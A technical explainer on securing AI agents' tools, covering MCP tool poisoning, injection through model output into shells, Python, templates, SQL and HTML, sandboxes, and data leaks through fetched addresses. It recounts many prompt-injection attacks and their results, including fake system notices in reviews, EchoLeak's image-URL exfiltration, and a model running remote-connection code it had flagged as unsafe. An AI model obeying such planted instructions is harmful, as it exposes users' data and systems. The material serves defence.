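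*MCP-ITP* (2026) automates a subtler form, implicit poisoning, where the description does not look malicious on its own. SkillSafe's *MCP Tool Poisoning*, a secondary account, reports a success rate of up to 84.2% across 12 agents for what appears to be the same work. This figure and the 72.8% are both maximums, so the typical rate is lower.

A careful user might read the description before approving the tool, but many applications show only a short summary. Even the full text may contain instructions the user can't see. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines instructions written in characters that have a code but no visible shape, which the model still receives as text.

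### Look-alike tools and later changes

Under MCP, tool names should be unique within a server but need not be unique across servers, so two connected servers can each offer a tool called `search`. The specification advises clients to tell them apart, for example by adding a prefix that identifies the server. It warns against relying on the name a server gives itself, because two servers can choose the same one. *MCPXKIT* (2025) describes attackers who copy a legitimate tool's name and claim in the description that the original is out of date.

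Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested a malicious server that copied the name and schema of an official file-reading tool and added one required field. A shared note, which the model read during the task, contained a request to put the name of the user's computer in that field. The guard looked up the approved schema by the tool's name, found that it did not forbid extra fields, and let the call through. The computer's name reached the attacker in 29 of 30 trials on three models, and in 23 of 30 when the user's request did not emphasize the note. Without the note, the models still filled in the field in 24 of 25 trials, but with a harmless value.

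One JSON Schema setting, `additionalProperties: false`, fixes this case by rejecting undeclared fields. With it, the guard denied every call that carried the extra field. Yet none of the 5,778 tools that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz collected from 106 widely used or official servers had a schema that rejected undeclared fields.

A harmless tool can also become malicious after the user has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull. The server returns a different description the next time the client requests its list of tools. Under MCP, a server that supports change notices should send them to subscribed clients, but an attacker has no reason to comply. The specification's rules for tools also do not require new approval when a description changes. A client can guard against this by storing a fingerprint of the approved description and schema and asking the user again if either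 changes. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced a scanner that checks for poisoned descriptions and rug pulls. Changing the description only bypasses approval, and the new description must still mislead the model for the attack to work.

### Labels for read-only and destructive tools

To help a client decide when to ask the user, MCP lets a server label its tools with annotations. Model Context Protocol (2026), in a March post on its official blog, explains the four that describe behaviour:

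| Annotation | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing | Possible use by a client |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems | True | Treat its results with suspicion |

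Under the defaults, an unlabelled tool counts as dangerous, so a client that follows them will ask before running it. Many servers provide no labels, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

A read-only label is a statement by whoever runs the server, much like the HTTP rule that a GET request should not ask for changes. A malicious server can put the label on a tool that deletes files, and a client that skips confirmation for read-only tools would then run that tool. During the original design discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use information it could not trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's title. The designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

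The July 2026 specification keeps the central rule that clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the documentation for its C# software kit, uses stricter wording and advises clients never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers. Neither document can establish which servers deserve trust. A company can reasonably rely on annotations from a server it runs itself, but according to the blog post, most clients trust any server the user has installed.

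Even an accurate label describes only one tool. A tool that searches a mailbox can be correctly labeled read-only, but an email it returns may contain a prompt injection that leads the model to call a different tool.

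## Model output run as code, shell commands or database queries

Once a call has passed these checks, the function runs. Many functions build a piece of text and pass it to an interpreter. Suppose the shop's staff can search for customers by surname, and the developer builds the database query by joining strings:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"
```

A query that inserts the searched name between single quotes works for Smith, but the apostrophe in O'Brien ends the value early, and the database tries to parse the rest of the name as part of the command. The database receives a single string that doesn't mark which characters came from the developer and which from the person searching. Someone who follows the apostrophe with valid SQL, the language of database queries, can therefore change what the query does. Security engineers call this injection,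 and it affects every interpreter that receives commands and data in the same string.

When a model supplies only a value, such as a surname, and the developer's code supplies the rest, the usual remedies for injection still work, because they don't depend on where the value came from. They work by keeping the value separate from the developer's code, so they can't help when the model writes the whole command, query or program. The developer then has to limit what the interpreter can do.

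| Interpreter | What the model may supply | What the interpreter does | Fix if the model supplies only a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | A file name or a command line | Starts programs | Start the program directly, with separate arguments |
| Python | A number, an expression or a script | Executes it with the application's permissions | Convert the value to a number or text without evaluating it |
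| Template engine | Text for a page or message | Evaluates expressions in the template | Keep the template fixed and insert the text as a value |
| SQL database | A search value or a query | Reads or changes records | Use a prepared statement |
| Browser | A reply, perhaps with formatting | Builds the page and runs its scripts | Encode the reply before displaying it |

### Shell commands

A shell splits a line of text into program names and arguments, then starts the programs. Some characters have special meanings, such as the semicolon, which ends one command and begins another.

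Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a flaw that the security company Snyk reported in `aws-mcp-server`, an MCP server for managing Amazon's cloud services. One of the server's tools ran commands for Amazon's command-line program. If the tool's argument contained a legitimate command followed by a separator and a second command, the server ran both. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-5277 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

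Such servers often run on a developer's computer, where an outside attacker can't connect to them. The attacker can instead plant an instruction in a file in a shared code repository. When the developer includes that file in a coding assistant's input and asks for a list of storage folders, the model may add the attacker's command to an otherwise normal tool call. The server then runs the attacker's command with its own permissions, which may include access to the developer's cloud account.

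The standard fix is to avoid the shell. In Python, the difference is small:

```python
subprocess.run("aws s3 ls " + folder, shell=True)   # a shell parses the whole line
subprocess.run(["aws", "s3", "ls", folder])         # folder is a single argument
```

In the second version, a semicolon in `folder` is part of the name, but this only prevents the model's text from starting another program. If the model writes the whole Amazon command, it can still write one that deletes files, and only the cloud account's permissions can prevent that.

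Another common defence is a list of permitted programs. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes how IBM's security researchers defeated one in 2025 while testing a proprietary assistant that investigates bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. The assistant's terminal tool allowed only listed programs, rejected certain options and blocked the characters that redirect output to files. But two of the listed programs, one for editing text and one for finding files, have little-known features that start other programs. The developers had banned one such option but missed another that does almost the same thing. Anyone who could file a bug report could therefore run arbitrary commands on the company's servers once a repository owner asked the assistant to look at the report.

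The developers had treated that request as consent to anything the assistant did, but the owner might not have been able to see the attacker's instructions. GitHub displays formatted text, so an attacker can hide words in the markup of a link that has no visible label. The assistant received the raw text, including the hidden words. The testers worked faster because they had access to the application's code, but they believe a determined attacker could have learned much the same from outside.

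If a list of allowed programs includes a flexible one, the assistant can do anything that program can do. The assistant mainly needed to list, read and search files, so the developers could have written a function for each task that doesn't call a shell.

### Python code

Language models make arithmetic mistakes, so early application frameworks had the model write a short Python program to calculate the answer. LangChain, for example, had a component for answering questions about tables of data. It inserted the user's question into a prompt, received Python code from the model and ran it on the application's server.

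Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of this design in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*. RCE stands for remote code execution, where an attacker runs code on someone else's machine. Their tool, LLMSmith, searched the source code of 11 frameworks for chains of calls from functions offered to application developers to functions that execute code. They found 20 vulnerabilities, 19 of which allowed remote code execution, and the frameworks' developers confirmed 17. The team then tried prompts on 51 applications that might be affected and succeeded against 17 of them, 16 through code execution and one through SQL injection.

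A chain of calls that ends in an interpreter is a flaw only if an attacker can influence what passes along it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, therefore tested running agents. Their tool, AgentFuzz, uses a language model to write a request that should lead the agent to a particular function. It measures how far the request gets through the agent's code and rewrites the request to get further. If the request reaches a sensitive operation, such as executing code or sending a query, the tool inserts a harmless test value and checks whether the value arrives there.

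The team chose 20 popular open-source agents with web interfaces and ran them on OpenAI's GPT-4o. AgentFuzz identified 828 places where the agents' code called a sensitive operation and found 34 flaws in 14 agents. LLMSmith reported 342 suspicious chains in the same 20 agents, but only 10 were real flaws.

One of the flaws was in a document-search tool that was supposed to check the user's permissions. If the search text contained a certain keyword, the tool split the text at a colon and passed the second half to Python's `eval` function, which executes an expression. The model passed the user's request to the tool as an argument, and the tool ran part of it as code. The model had not been misled about its task, since the user had asked it to search for that text.

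All 34 flaws were exploitable in practice. Fourteen required prompt injection to get past the developer's instructions or the model's own refusals, and five required bypassing restrictions on the code, so at least 15 required neither. Liu and colleagues observe that agent developers often write safety rules into the prompt where they could use a check in code instead. For example, the prompt for TaskWeaver, a Microsoft agent, included this instruction: "Planner must reject the User's request if it contains potential security risks."

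The team examined 83 of the places that AgentFuzz had cleared. In 78 of them, users could not influence the value. In four, developers had written a strict check that protected the operation, for example by letting only certain numbers through. The last was a real flaw that AgentFuzz had missed because the agent stored the attacker's text and executed it only in a later exchange. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws among all the places it cleared, although one case is a weak basis for an estimate.

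An application that needs the model to write whole programs can parse each one and run only a permitted subset of the language. *STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at Capital One, an American bank. The system converts a program into a syntax tree, a structured representation of its statements, and rejects the program if the tree contains anything outside the subset, such as a forbidden import. Otherwise, it executes the statements one at a time, with time limits on calls to outside tools.

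On a test set that the team built, STELP blocked all 470 unsafe programs and ran 98.1% of the 164 safe ones. A language model had created the unsafe programs by inserting known kinds of flaw, and these are much easier to block than programs from an attacker looking for gaps in the subset. STELP also gave the correct output for all 361 programs in another test, but the team had selected programs that fitted the subset, so the result doesn't show how many ordinary programs STELP would refuse. Like a schema, a permitted subset lets through a program that cancels the wrong order.

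### Server templates

A template is a page or message with gaps for the application to fill. In Jinja2, a template engine for Python, double braces mark an expression, and the engine replaces the expression with its result. Developers can use a model's text safely or unsafely:

```python
Template(reply).render()                      # evaluates any expressions in the reply
Template("Note: {{ text }}").render(text=reply)   # inserts the reply as a value
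```

In the first version, the model's reply is itself the template. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an agent with this formatting flaw. An attacker could induce the model to include a malicious expression in its reply. The expression could start from an ordinary piece of text, move through Python's internal objects and reach a function that runs operating-system commands, giving the attacker control similar to shell access.

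The second version removes the flaw because Jinja2 does not evaluate expressions inside a value. If the result goes into a web page, the application must also encode it for the browser.

### HTML in the browser

Chat applications often convert a model's reply to HTML, the markup language of web pages, to show headings, links and tables. If the reply contains a script and the application inserts it into the page unchanged, the browser runs the script with the same access as the site's own code, which is known as cross-site scripting.

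Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recount a demonstration on the chat site of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. The prompt contained a string in Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and an instruction to decode it and return only the result. The model returned markup containing a script, and the chat page displayed it without escaping it, so the script could read the user's login token and cookies. A filter that searched the prompt for scripts would have found none, because the script was still encoded there.

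To use this against someone else, an attacker needs to get the text into the victim's conversation, for example through a document the victim asks the model to summarise. An attacker can also exploit stored replies. If the shop's assistant summarises complaints for a staff page, a customer could write a complaint that leads the model to put a script in the summary, and the script would run in the browser of every employee who opened the page.

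The remedy is to encode the text when displaying it. The character `<` becomes `&lt;`, which the browser shows as `<` instead of treating it as the start of a tag. If the application needs formatting, it can pass the HTML through a sanitiser that keeps only approved tags and attributes. Checking earlier is less reliable, because the model may decode, translate or reassemble text after the check.

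### Database queries

For SQL, the usual protection is a prepared statement. The application first sends the query with placeholders for the values:

```sql
SELECT status FROM orders WHERE order_id = ? AND customer_id = ?
```

The database parses this text, which fixes the structure of the query, and then receives the values separately, so an apostrophe in a value no longer has special meaning. If `get_order` works this way, nothing the model writes as an order number can turn the lookup into a deletion.

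The second condition checks ownership, using the `customer_id` from the login. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian report that a public chatbot looked up an order number from the conversation without checking who was asking. The numbers followed a predictable pattern, and the chatbot gave out other customers' email addresses and delivery details. A prepared statement with only the first condition would have returned the same records.

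Some assistants have to answer questions that the developer did not foresee, such as "Which of my orders arrived late this year?" For these, the model may write the entire query. The application can still send it as a prepared statement, but the database will parse whatever structure the model has written. An attacker who influences the model's output can therefore change the command itself, and placeholders give no protection against this.

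Pedro, Carreira and colleagues tested this design on a simulated job site in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023), later published at the ICSE 2025 software engineering conference. The assistant used LangChain and GPT-3.5, and its account could read and change the whole database. With LangChain's standard prompt, users could delete a table, change another user's phone number or list all users just by asking the assistant. Each of these attacks succeeded in all 30 trials.

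The team then added a rule to the prompt telling the model to write only queries that read data. A plain instruction to ignore the rule failed, but the attack worked every time when it included an invented record of the same forbidden command succeeding earlier. Another rule limited answers to the current user's own data. When a user asked for someone else's email address, the model added a condition that made the result empty, but it left the condition out if the user claimed to be that person.

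In the most serious attack, the attacker placed instructions in a job advertisement, which the site stored in its database, and never used the chatbot. When the victim asked about available jobs, the chatbot retrieved the advertisement, changed the victim's email address to the attacker's, and answered the question without mentioning the change. The attack required an agent that could run several queries for one question. Attempts to reproduce it on GPT-4 failed. Newer models generally resist injection better, but the database still executes any query that the chatbot's account allows.

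Pedro and colleagues tried four defences on a bookshop application:

| Attack | Read-only account | Query rewriting | Second model checks results | User's data loaded in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User has records changed or deleted | Stops it | No | No | No |
| User reads other people's data | No | Stops it | No | Stops it |
| Stored text falsifies an answer | No | No | Can stop it | No |
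| Stored text has records changed | Stops it | No | Can stop it | No |

The application connects the chatbot to the database through a read-only account, and the rest of the site through an account that can also write. The database enforces the read-only restriction, so it holds even if an attacker misleads the model. But the read-only account can still read every customer's records in the tables it has access to.

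Query rewriting deals with that problem. A parser analyses the model's query and replaces each sensitive table with a smaller query that returns only the current user's rows. For the shop, a query for all courier notes would become:

```sql
SELECT courier_note FROM (
  SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 5
) AS own_orders
```

The outer query can select only from customer 5's orders, however broadly the model phrases it. Rewriting the query took 1.87 milliseconds on average. But the developer has to list the sensitive tables, and any table they forget remains unprotected. An allow-list is safer because the parser rejects any query that uses a table or function not on the list, contains more than one statement or does anything other than read data.

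The parser must also interpret the query exactly as the database does, or an attacker could exploit the difference, as Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz did with repeated JSON fields. Some databases avoid this risk by attaching the condition to the table itself, a feature known as row-level security in PostgreSQL, which the team used. The user's identity must then come from a setting that the model's query cannot change.

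The other two defences are more limited. Loading the user's data into the prompt removes the need to query for it, but only suits small amounts of data. The second model checks query results for injected instructions before the first model receives them. Each check added about 0.4 seconds, and an attacker may be able to mislead the second model too. However, it was the only one of the four defences that stopped a planted product review from falsifying an answer, because that attack needs only an ordinary read.

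A read-only database account doesn't restrict other interpreters in the same application, such as one that runs code on the application's own server. JFrog, a software security company, disclosed a flaw (CVE-2024-5565) in Vanna.AI, a tool that turns questions into SQL, through which prompt injection could lead to code execution.

### Evidence from published advisories

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026 and that mentioned language models or related software. They found no new kind of coding error. The most common categories were code injection (24 advisories), command injection (22) and unsafe deserialisation (22). Deserialisation rebuilds program objects from stored data and can execute code hidden in that data. Another 19 advisories concerned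 cross-site scripting and 11 SQL injection. About a fifth of the flaws had no fix when the team collected the data.

These counts do not measure how often an attack went through a model. The researchers chose the advisories by keyword, and 35 of them affected packages that had little to do with language models. When they examined 100 of the more relevant advisories by hand, they assigned 18 to prompt injection and 12 to improper output handling, with 10 in both groups. Most of the other flaws were in the surrounding software, such as missing login requirements.

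The advisories have no field for a model's involvement. One classifies a template flaw in spacy-llm, a package that connects language models to text-processing software, as code injection. The category is accurate but doesn't tell a developer that the dangerous text can arrive through a prompt or a model's reply. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) addresses this gap by dividing 116 vulnerabilities into those with a model in the loop and those elsewhere in the software around models.

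Researchers are also building tools to find paths from a model's output to an interpreter before attackers do. In *TaintP2X*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 75 open-source repositories for such paths, and developers have confirmed seven vulnerabilities as a result. The true number may be higher, because confirmation depends on developers responding and a search of source code can miss paths.

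### Sandboxes for generated code

An application that has to run arbitrary code from a model can use a sandbox, which limits what the code can reach. Some sandboxes work by restricting the programming language itself, such as by removing dangerous functions from Python. These restrictions are hard to make complete because Python's objects are linked, so code can often reach a removed function by another route. AgentFuzz reports bypassing such restrictions in all five cases where exploitation required it.

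A container is usually a stronger barrier because it keeps the code's files and processes separate from the rest of the machine. But the code can still use anything the developer has put in the container and anything the container can connect to. Liu and colleagues point out that an agent's container often holds a paid API key for a language model and may have access to a database of user records. An attacker can steal the key or delete the records without leaving the container.

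Eykholt and colleagues found several such weaknesses in their second test, on a commercial platform where customers build their own agents. Customers could give an agent a Python interpreter or write new tools for it. When the testers asked for code that would open a remote connection to the container, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. The tool builder also had a debugging page that ran a customer's code without involving the model, so the container was the only protection.

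The container provided little isolation. Code inside it could connect to any internet address, which would let an attacker control the container remotely and send data out. The container also held security certificates and the addresses of internal services. Files remained after a session ended, so one customer might have been able to read what another had left behind. In the GitHub assistant from the first test, the container could reach cloud storage with copies of other repositories.

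The developers had assumed their cloud systems were secure enough because those systems had hosted ordinary applications for some time. But these agents ran code that outsiders could influence, while an ordinary application runs only the functions its developers wrote. A safer container would start empty for each session, hold no passwords or keys, and block network connections except to approved addresses. Restricting connections also helps against server-side request forgery, in which an attacker uses the server to reach internal addresses.

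Isolation alone doesn't limit how much work the code can do. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (2026) reports 36 flaws, across 16 of 20 popular open-source agents, that let an attacker exhaust an agent's resources through ordinary-language requests. Limits on time, memory and the number of model calls can contain such attacks but may also stop a large legitimate task.

Sandboxes have drawbacks. Shinde and colleagues note that starting a new container for each request causes delays and that controlled network access is complicated to set up. Liu and colleagues argued in 2023 that strict limits could break functions the frameworks were meant to provide. Developers therefore have an incentive to reuse containers and open the network, two of the weaknesses the IBM team found.

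Even when a sandbox isolates the model's code well, the application still has to decide what to do with the result. If the code miscalculates a refund, the shop will pay the wrong amount unless another function compares the refund with the price of the order.

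## Why a tool that only fetches pages can still change things

Giving a model a tool that only reads web pages is riskier than it looks. Suppose the shop's assistant uses a tool called `fetch_page` to read a courier's tracking page and tell a customer where a parcel is. The tool takes an address, sends a GET request and returns the text of the page. It cannot fill in a form or make a payment. But the server at that address may change something when the request arrives, and the address may carry private information to whoever runs the server.

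### What "safe" means in HTTP

The HTTP standard calls a request method safe if its defined meaning is essentially read-only, which is true of GET but not POST. A client using a safe method "does not request, and does not expect, any state change" on the server, according to the 2014 edition, quoted in *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident* by the software consultancy thoughtbot. The current edition, Fielding's *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110, 2022), has the same definition.

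The definition covers what the client asks for, not what the server does. Most servers log every request, and MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* gives logs and statistics as examples of changes that a safe request may cause. The standard allows such side effects because the client didn't ask for them. When an address selects an action, such as one ending in `page?do=delete`, the standard requires the site's owner to make sure that a GET request doesn't perform that action. But nothing in the protocol stops a server from deleting a record when it receives a GET request, and a client can't tell from the address alone whether the developers followed the rule.

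Many developers have broken the rule that GET requests shouldn't change anything, because doing so was convenient. An ordinary link sends a GET request, while a POST request needs a form or a script. On a page listing fifty items, fifty "delete" links are easier to write than fifty forms. HTTP also has a DELETE method, but links and plain HTML forms can't send it, and Fielding notes that relatively few resources allow it.

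### Google Web Accelerator

Because GET is supposed to be harmless, programs can fetch pages before anyone asks for them. Google released a test version of one such program, Web Accelerator, on 4 May 2005. It worked alongside the user's browser and requested linked pages in advance so they would open faster if the user clicked.

Two days later, *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on 37signals' blog Signal v. Noise, reported that customers' pages were vanishing from Backpack, the company's new application for organising personal information. The accelerator had been requesting every link on the page, including the ones that deleted things.

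The developers had a login and a confirmation box to prevent accidental deletions, but neither stopped the accelerator. It worked from the user's own computer and saw whatever the logged-in user saw. The confirmation box was a script that ran when somebody clicked the delete link, but the accelerator read the link's address from the page and requested it directly, so the script never ran. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, pointed out both problems on the same day.

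Hicks (2005) reports in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* that a few customers also complained of deleted accounts. The company blocked the accelerator within 30 minutes of finding the cause. Another user couldn't stay signed in to his email, apparently because the accelerator kept requesting the sign-out link.

Google had tried to avoid such links. Marissa Mayer, then its director of consumer web products, told Hicks that the accelerator skipped addresses containing a question mark, since a link that deleted something would typically have one. She accepted that this guess about how developers write addresses might be wrong. An address like `/items/17/delete`, for example, could delete something without containing a question mark. A filter that tries to recognise dangerous addresses for a model's tool has the same problem.

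Developers disagreed about who was at fault. Jason Fried, the president of 37signals, acknowledged that deletions should use buttons instead of links, but argued that Google had to account for how existing sites worked. Under the standard then in force, GET "SHOULD NOT" do more than retrieve, a phrase that in internet standards permits exceptions for good reasons. In the comments on the Signal v. Noise post, the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson argued that many developers had treated a login as a good enough reason, because automated visitors had never been able to get past one. Another programmer, Ian Bicking, observed that Mozilla's browser also fetched pages in advance, but only where a site had marked the links for prefetching.

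Other commenters replied that the applications were already broken and the accelerator had only exposed the fault. They were right about the standard, but customers still lost data. An AI agent working in a browser where the user is logged in brings the problem back, because it is also automated software using pages that developers designed for people.

### GET-only browsing for language models

OpenAI's WebGPT, a 2021 research model, answered questions by searching the web through a text-only browser. Its developers, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, recognised that this browsing could have side effects. They wrote that a model able to submit forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer, and that training might reward it for doing so. WebGPT could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links. The developers judged the remaining risk very low, partly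 because the model wasn't capable enough to find a way around those limits.

In March 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a browsing plugin that could send only GET requests, so it could not submit forms. OpenAI said this restriction reduced certain safety risks but did not eliminate them. In 2026, OpenAI agents that could send only GET requests wrote to a public wiki that saves edits sent as GET requests, according to TNW's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting*.

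The restriction is still worthwhile because it prevents purchases, posts and deletions on every site that follows the standard, as most of the important ones do. But the server that receives a request determines what the request does. If a tool can reach any address on the internet, its developer is relying on every site's programmers to have followed the standard, including those who wrote their software decades ago.

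### Requests from inside the network

Where the request comes from also matters. The shop's `fetch_page` function runs on the shop's server, which can reach addresses that a customer's computer can't, such as those of the warehouse system on the internal network and of programs on the server itself. Attackers exploit this reach in server-side request forgery (SSRF).

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is an old flaw in applications that fetch addresses supplied by users. It is serious because developers often protect internal systems only by making them unreachable from outside. An administrative page may have no login because only staff computers are supposed to reach it. Cloud providers offer a metadata service, an internal address where a server can look up information about itself, sometimes including temporary passwords for other cloud services. If a model chooses the address to fetch,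 an attacker who can influence the model may be able to reach these internal systems.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a small web application, TicketOracle, to measure how readily models would take part. Its chat assistant answers questions about concerts. The model's only tool, `fetch_event_data`, takes any address, sends a GET request from the server and returns the start of the response. An administrative program on the same server can list and delete users. It listens only on the loopback address, which a computer uses to contact itself, so nobody outside can connect to it. It requires no login and deletes a user in response to a GET request.

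The attacker in this study has no password and can only type in the chat or post a concert review. In the direct attacks, the attacker claims to be in an authorised maintenance mode and asks the assistant to fetch an internal address. They have to guess that address, but administrative pages often follow common naming patterns. The assistant's tool then sends the request from inside the server, and the administrative program deletes a user.

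The team tried four direct attacks on seven models. In the first, the reply revealed whether a program was listening at a particular port, a numbered connection point on the server. In the second, the assistant disclosed users' personal details. The third deleted a user and returned a confirmation. The fourth made the same kind of change but returned an empty response, so the team checked the server's log to see whether it worked. The last column below gives results for an attack through a planted review. Each figure is the number of successes in ten trials.

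| Model | Probe a port | Read user records | Delete a user | Change with empty response | Planted review, with allow-list in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
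| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The deletion succeeded in every trial on five of the seven models and in none on GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. On some models, it succeeded more often than the attempt to read user records. GPT-oss, for example, never passed on the records but deleted a user every time. The models may have learned to recognise personal data as sensitive, while a deletion looked like one more address to fetch, though the study didn't test that explanation.

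### An allow-list in the prompt

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian then added an allow-list to the assistant's instructions. It listed the permitted addresses and concerts and told the model to refuse anything else. This stopped all four direct attacks on all seven models, but the tool would still fetch any address it received.

In the indirect attack, the attacker posted a concert review containing a fake system notice. According to the notice, the allow-list now included the internal address with the user records, and the assistant should fetch it at once. Later, an innocent user asked what people thought of the concert. The assistant fetched the reviews and read the notice, and when it ran on Llama 3.3, it also fetched the records. In the published example, its answer praises the show's pyrotechnics and lists users' home addresses and phone numbers. The attack worked in all ten trials on Llama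 3.3 and in none on the other six models.

Without the allow-list, planted reviews had succeeded in six of ten trials on Llama 3.3 and five of ten on GPT-oss. The list therefore appears to have protected GPT-oss and made Llama 3.3 more vulnerable. The effect on Llama 3.3 is doubtful, because the team also added text to the review to overcome the list, and the model may have responded to that text instead. In either case, a check in the application's code would have rejected the internal address, since a review cannot change the list that the code checks against.

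The study shows that a GET-only tool can delete a record, but its success rates are a poor guide to other applications. The team built the application to be vulnerable and left out every check on the address. The attacker also supplied the exact address, so the model never had to find it. All ten trials of an attack took place in one conversation, so the model's earlier answers were part of its input, and a model that had complied once may have been more likely to comply again. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the opposite pattern, as its refusals of the port probe shrank from long explanations to almost single words.

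Even if the trials had been independent, zero successes in ten would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The team did not refine its prompts against the models that refused, as a determined attacker would. The figures may also understate some effects because, except in the attack with an empty response, a trial counted as a success only if the model fetched the address and repeated the result to the user. If a model deleted the user without repeating the result, the trial would have counted as a failed attack. The team ran the tests in April 2026, and several of the developers have since released newer models.

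### How an address carries data out

A fetch can also do harm when the server changes nothing and the request is fully read-only under the HTTP standard. A client requests a page by sending the server the page's address, which can contain almost any text. If the courier's note in an order record leads the assistant to fetch a page from an attacker's site with the customer's phone number at the end of the address, the attacker can read the number in the site's log.

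OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that such a request may happen in the background, for example when an application loads an image or previews a link. The assistant's visible answer need not mention the private data.

An attacker may not need the model to have a fetch tool. Many chat applications display images in a model's reply, and the browser requests each image's address as soon as the reply appears, without a click. If the model has written private data into that address, the user's browser sends the data to the server at that address. Removing scripts from the reply, which prevents cross-site scripting, doesn't prevent this, because an image is ordinary formatting.

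In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a person's emails and files. An attacker could steal information from Copilot by sending one email. The recipient didn't have to open the email or click anything. When the recipient later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email along with genuine documents. Instructions in the email led the model to put information from those documents into the address of an image, which the browser then loaded.

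Microsoft had several defences against this. A filter looked for prompt injection in incoming text, another step removed outside links from replies, and the page's security policy allowed the browser to load images only from approved domains. Aim Security's researchers worded the email so that the filter missed it and wrote links in a less common format that the second step did not recognise. To get past the policy, they had the browser request the image from a Microsoft service on an approved domain, which then contacted the attacker's server. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported that it had not affected any customers.

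### Link previews

Many applications fetch a link's title and description as soon as the link appears in a conversation. If the model wrote the link, that request can leak data in the same way as a request for an image. The title and description can also contain an attack, because the application may add them to the model's input before the user has seen the page.

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested this second route at eBay. A user asked an agent to summarise a page, and the agent automatically fetched the page's title, description and text. The attacker could put instructions in any of these, including the description, which people don't normally see. The instructions told the agent to send a web request containing an access key from its input, supposedly to check the connection. Data left the system in about 89% of 480 runs. Checks on the agent's final answer missed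 95% of the successful attacks because the answer was usually a harmless summary.

That success rate is high partly because of the setup. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small, already old model, with almost no standing instructions. The researchers also placed the secret directly in the model's input. A current large model would probably resist these simple attacks more often. The finding about checks on the answer is more likely to apply elsewhere, because a check that reads only the answer can't detect a request that the answer doesn't mention.

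Lan and colleagues also had the agent split the secret across several requests. Splitting it reduced their measure of single-request leakage by 73% and got past simple filters that look for a complete password or key. Defences in the prompt helped little in their tests. Limiting the domains the agent could contact and examining where redirects led worked considerably better.

### OpenAI's check for public addresses

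OpenAI considers a list of trusted domains insufficient for a general assistant. Many legitimate sites have redirects, which forward a visitor to another address, so a request can begin at a trusted site and end at an attacker's. A check on the first domain alone would miss this. A strict list would also block much of the web and produce so many warnings that people might start clicking through them without reading. The shop's assistant is an easier case because it needs to contact only a few couriers.

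In January 2026 OpenAI described a check on the exact address that ChatGPT is about to fetch automatically. A separate crawler, which has no access to anyone's conversations or accounts, records public web addresses much as a search engine does. If the address is in this index, the system loads it, because an address the crawler has already recorded is unlikely to contain a secret from the current conversation. Otherwise, the system either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

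This would stop an attack that adds a customer's phone number to an address, unless the user ignored the warning. It wouldn't necessarily stop one in which the choice of address conveys the information. Suppose an attacker publishes 32 ordinary pages and waits for the crawler to record them. An agent's choice among *n* pages can convey log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, so each request for one of these pages can convey 5 bits. Four requests would be enough for a six-digit login code, because 32<sup>4</sup> is slightly more than a million. This attack is slower and requires the model to follow more complicated instructions, and a limit on repeated requests to one site would hinder it.

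OpenAI claims only that the check prevents quiet leaks through the URL itself. The check doesn't make a page's content trustworthy. It also doesn't show what a request will do, because the index could include a public link that changes something when fetched.

### Fixes on the server

The most direct remedy for a state-changing GET is to stop the server from acting on it. In Flask, the Python framework that TicketOracle uses, a route answers GET requests unless the developer specifies another method:

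```python
@app.route("/orders/<order_id>/cancel")                    # a GET request cancels the order
@app.route("/orders/<order_id>/cancel", methods=["POST"])  # a GET request returns an error
```

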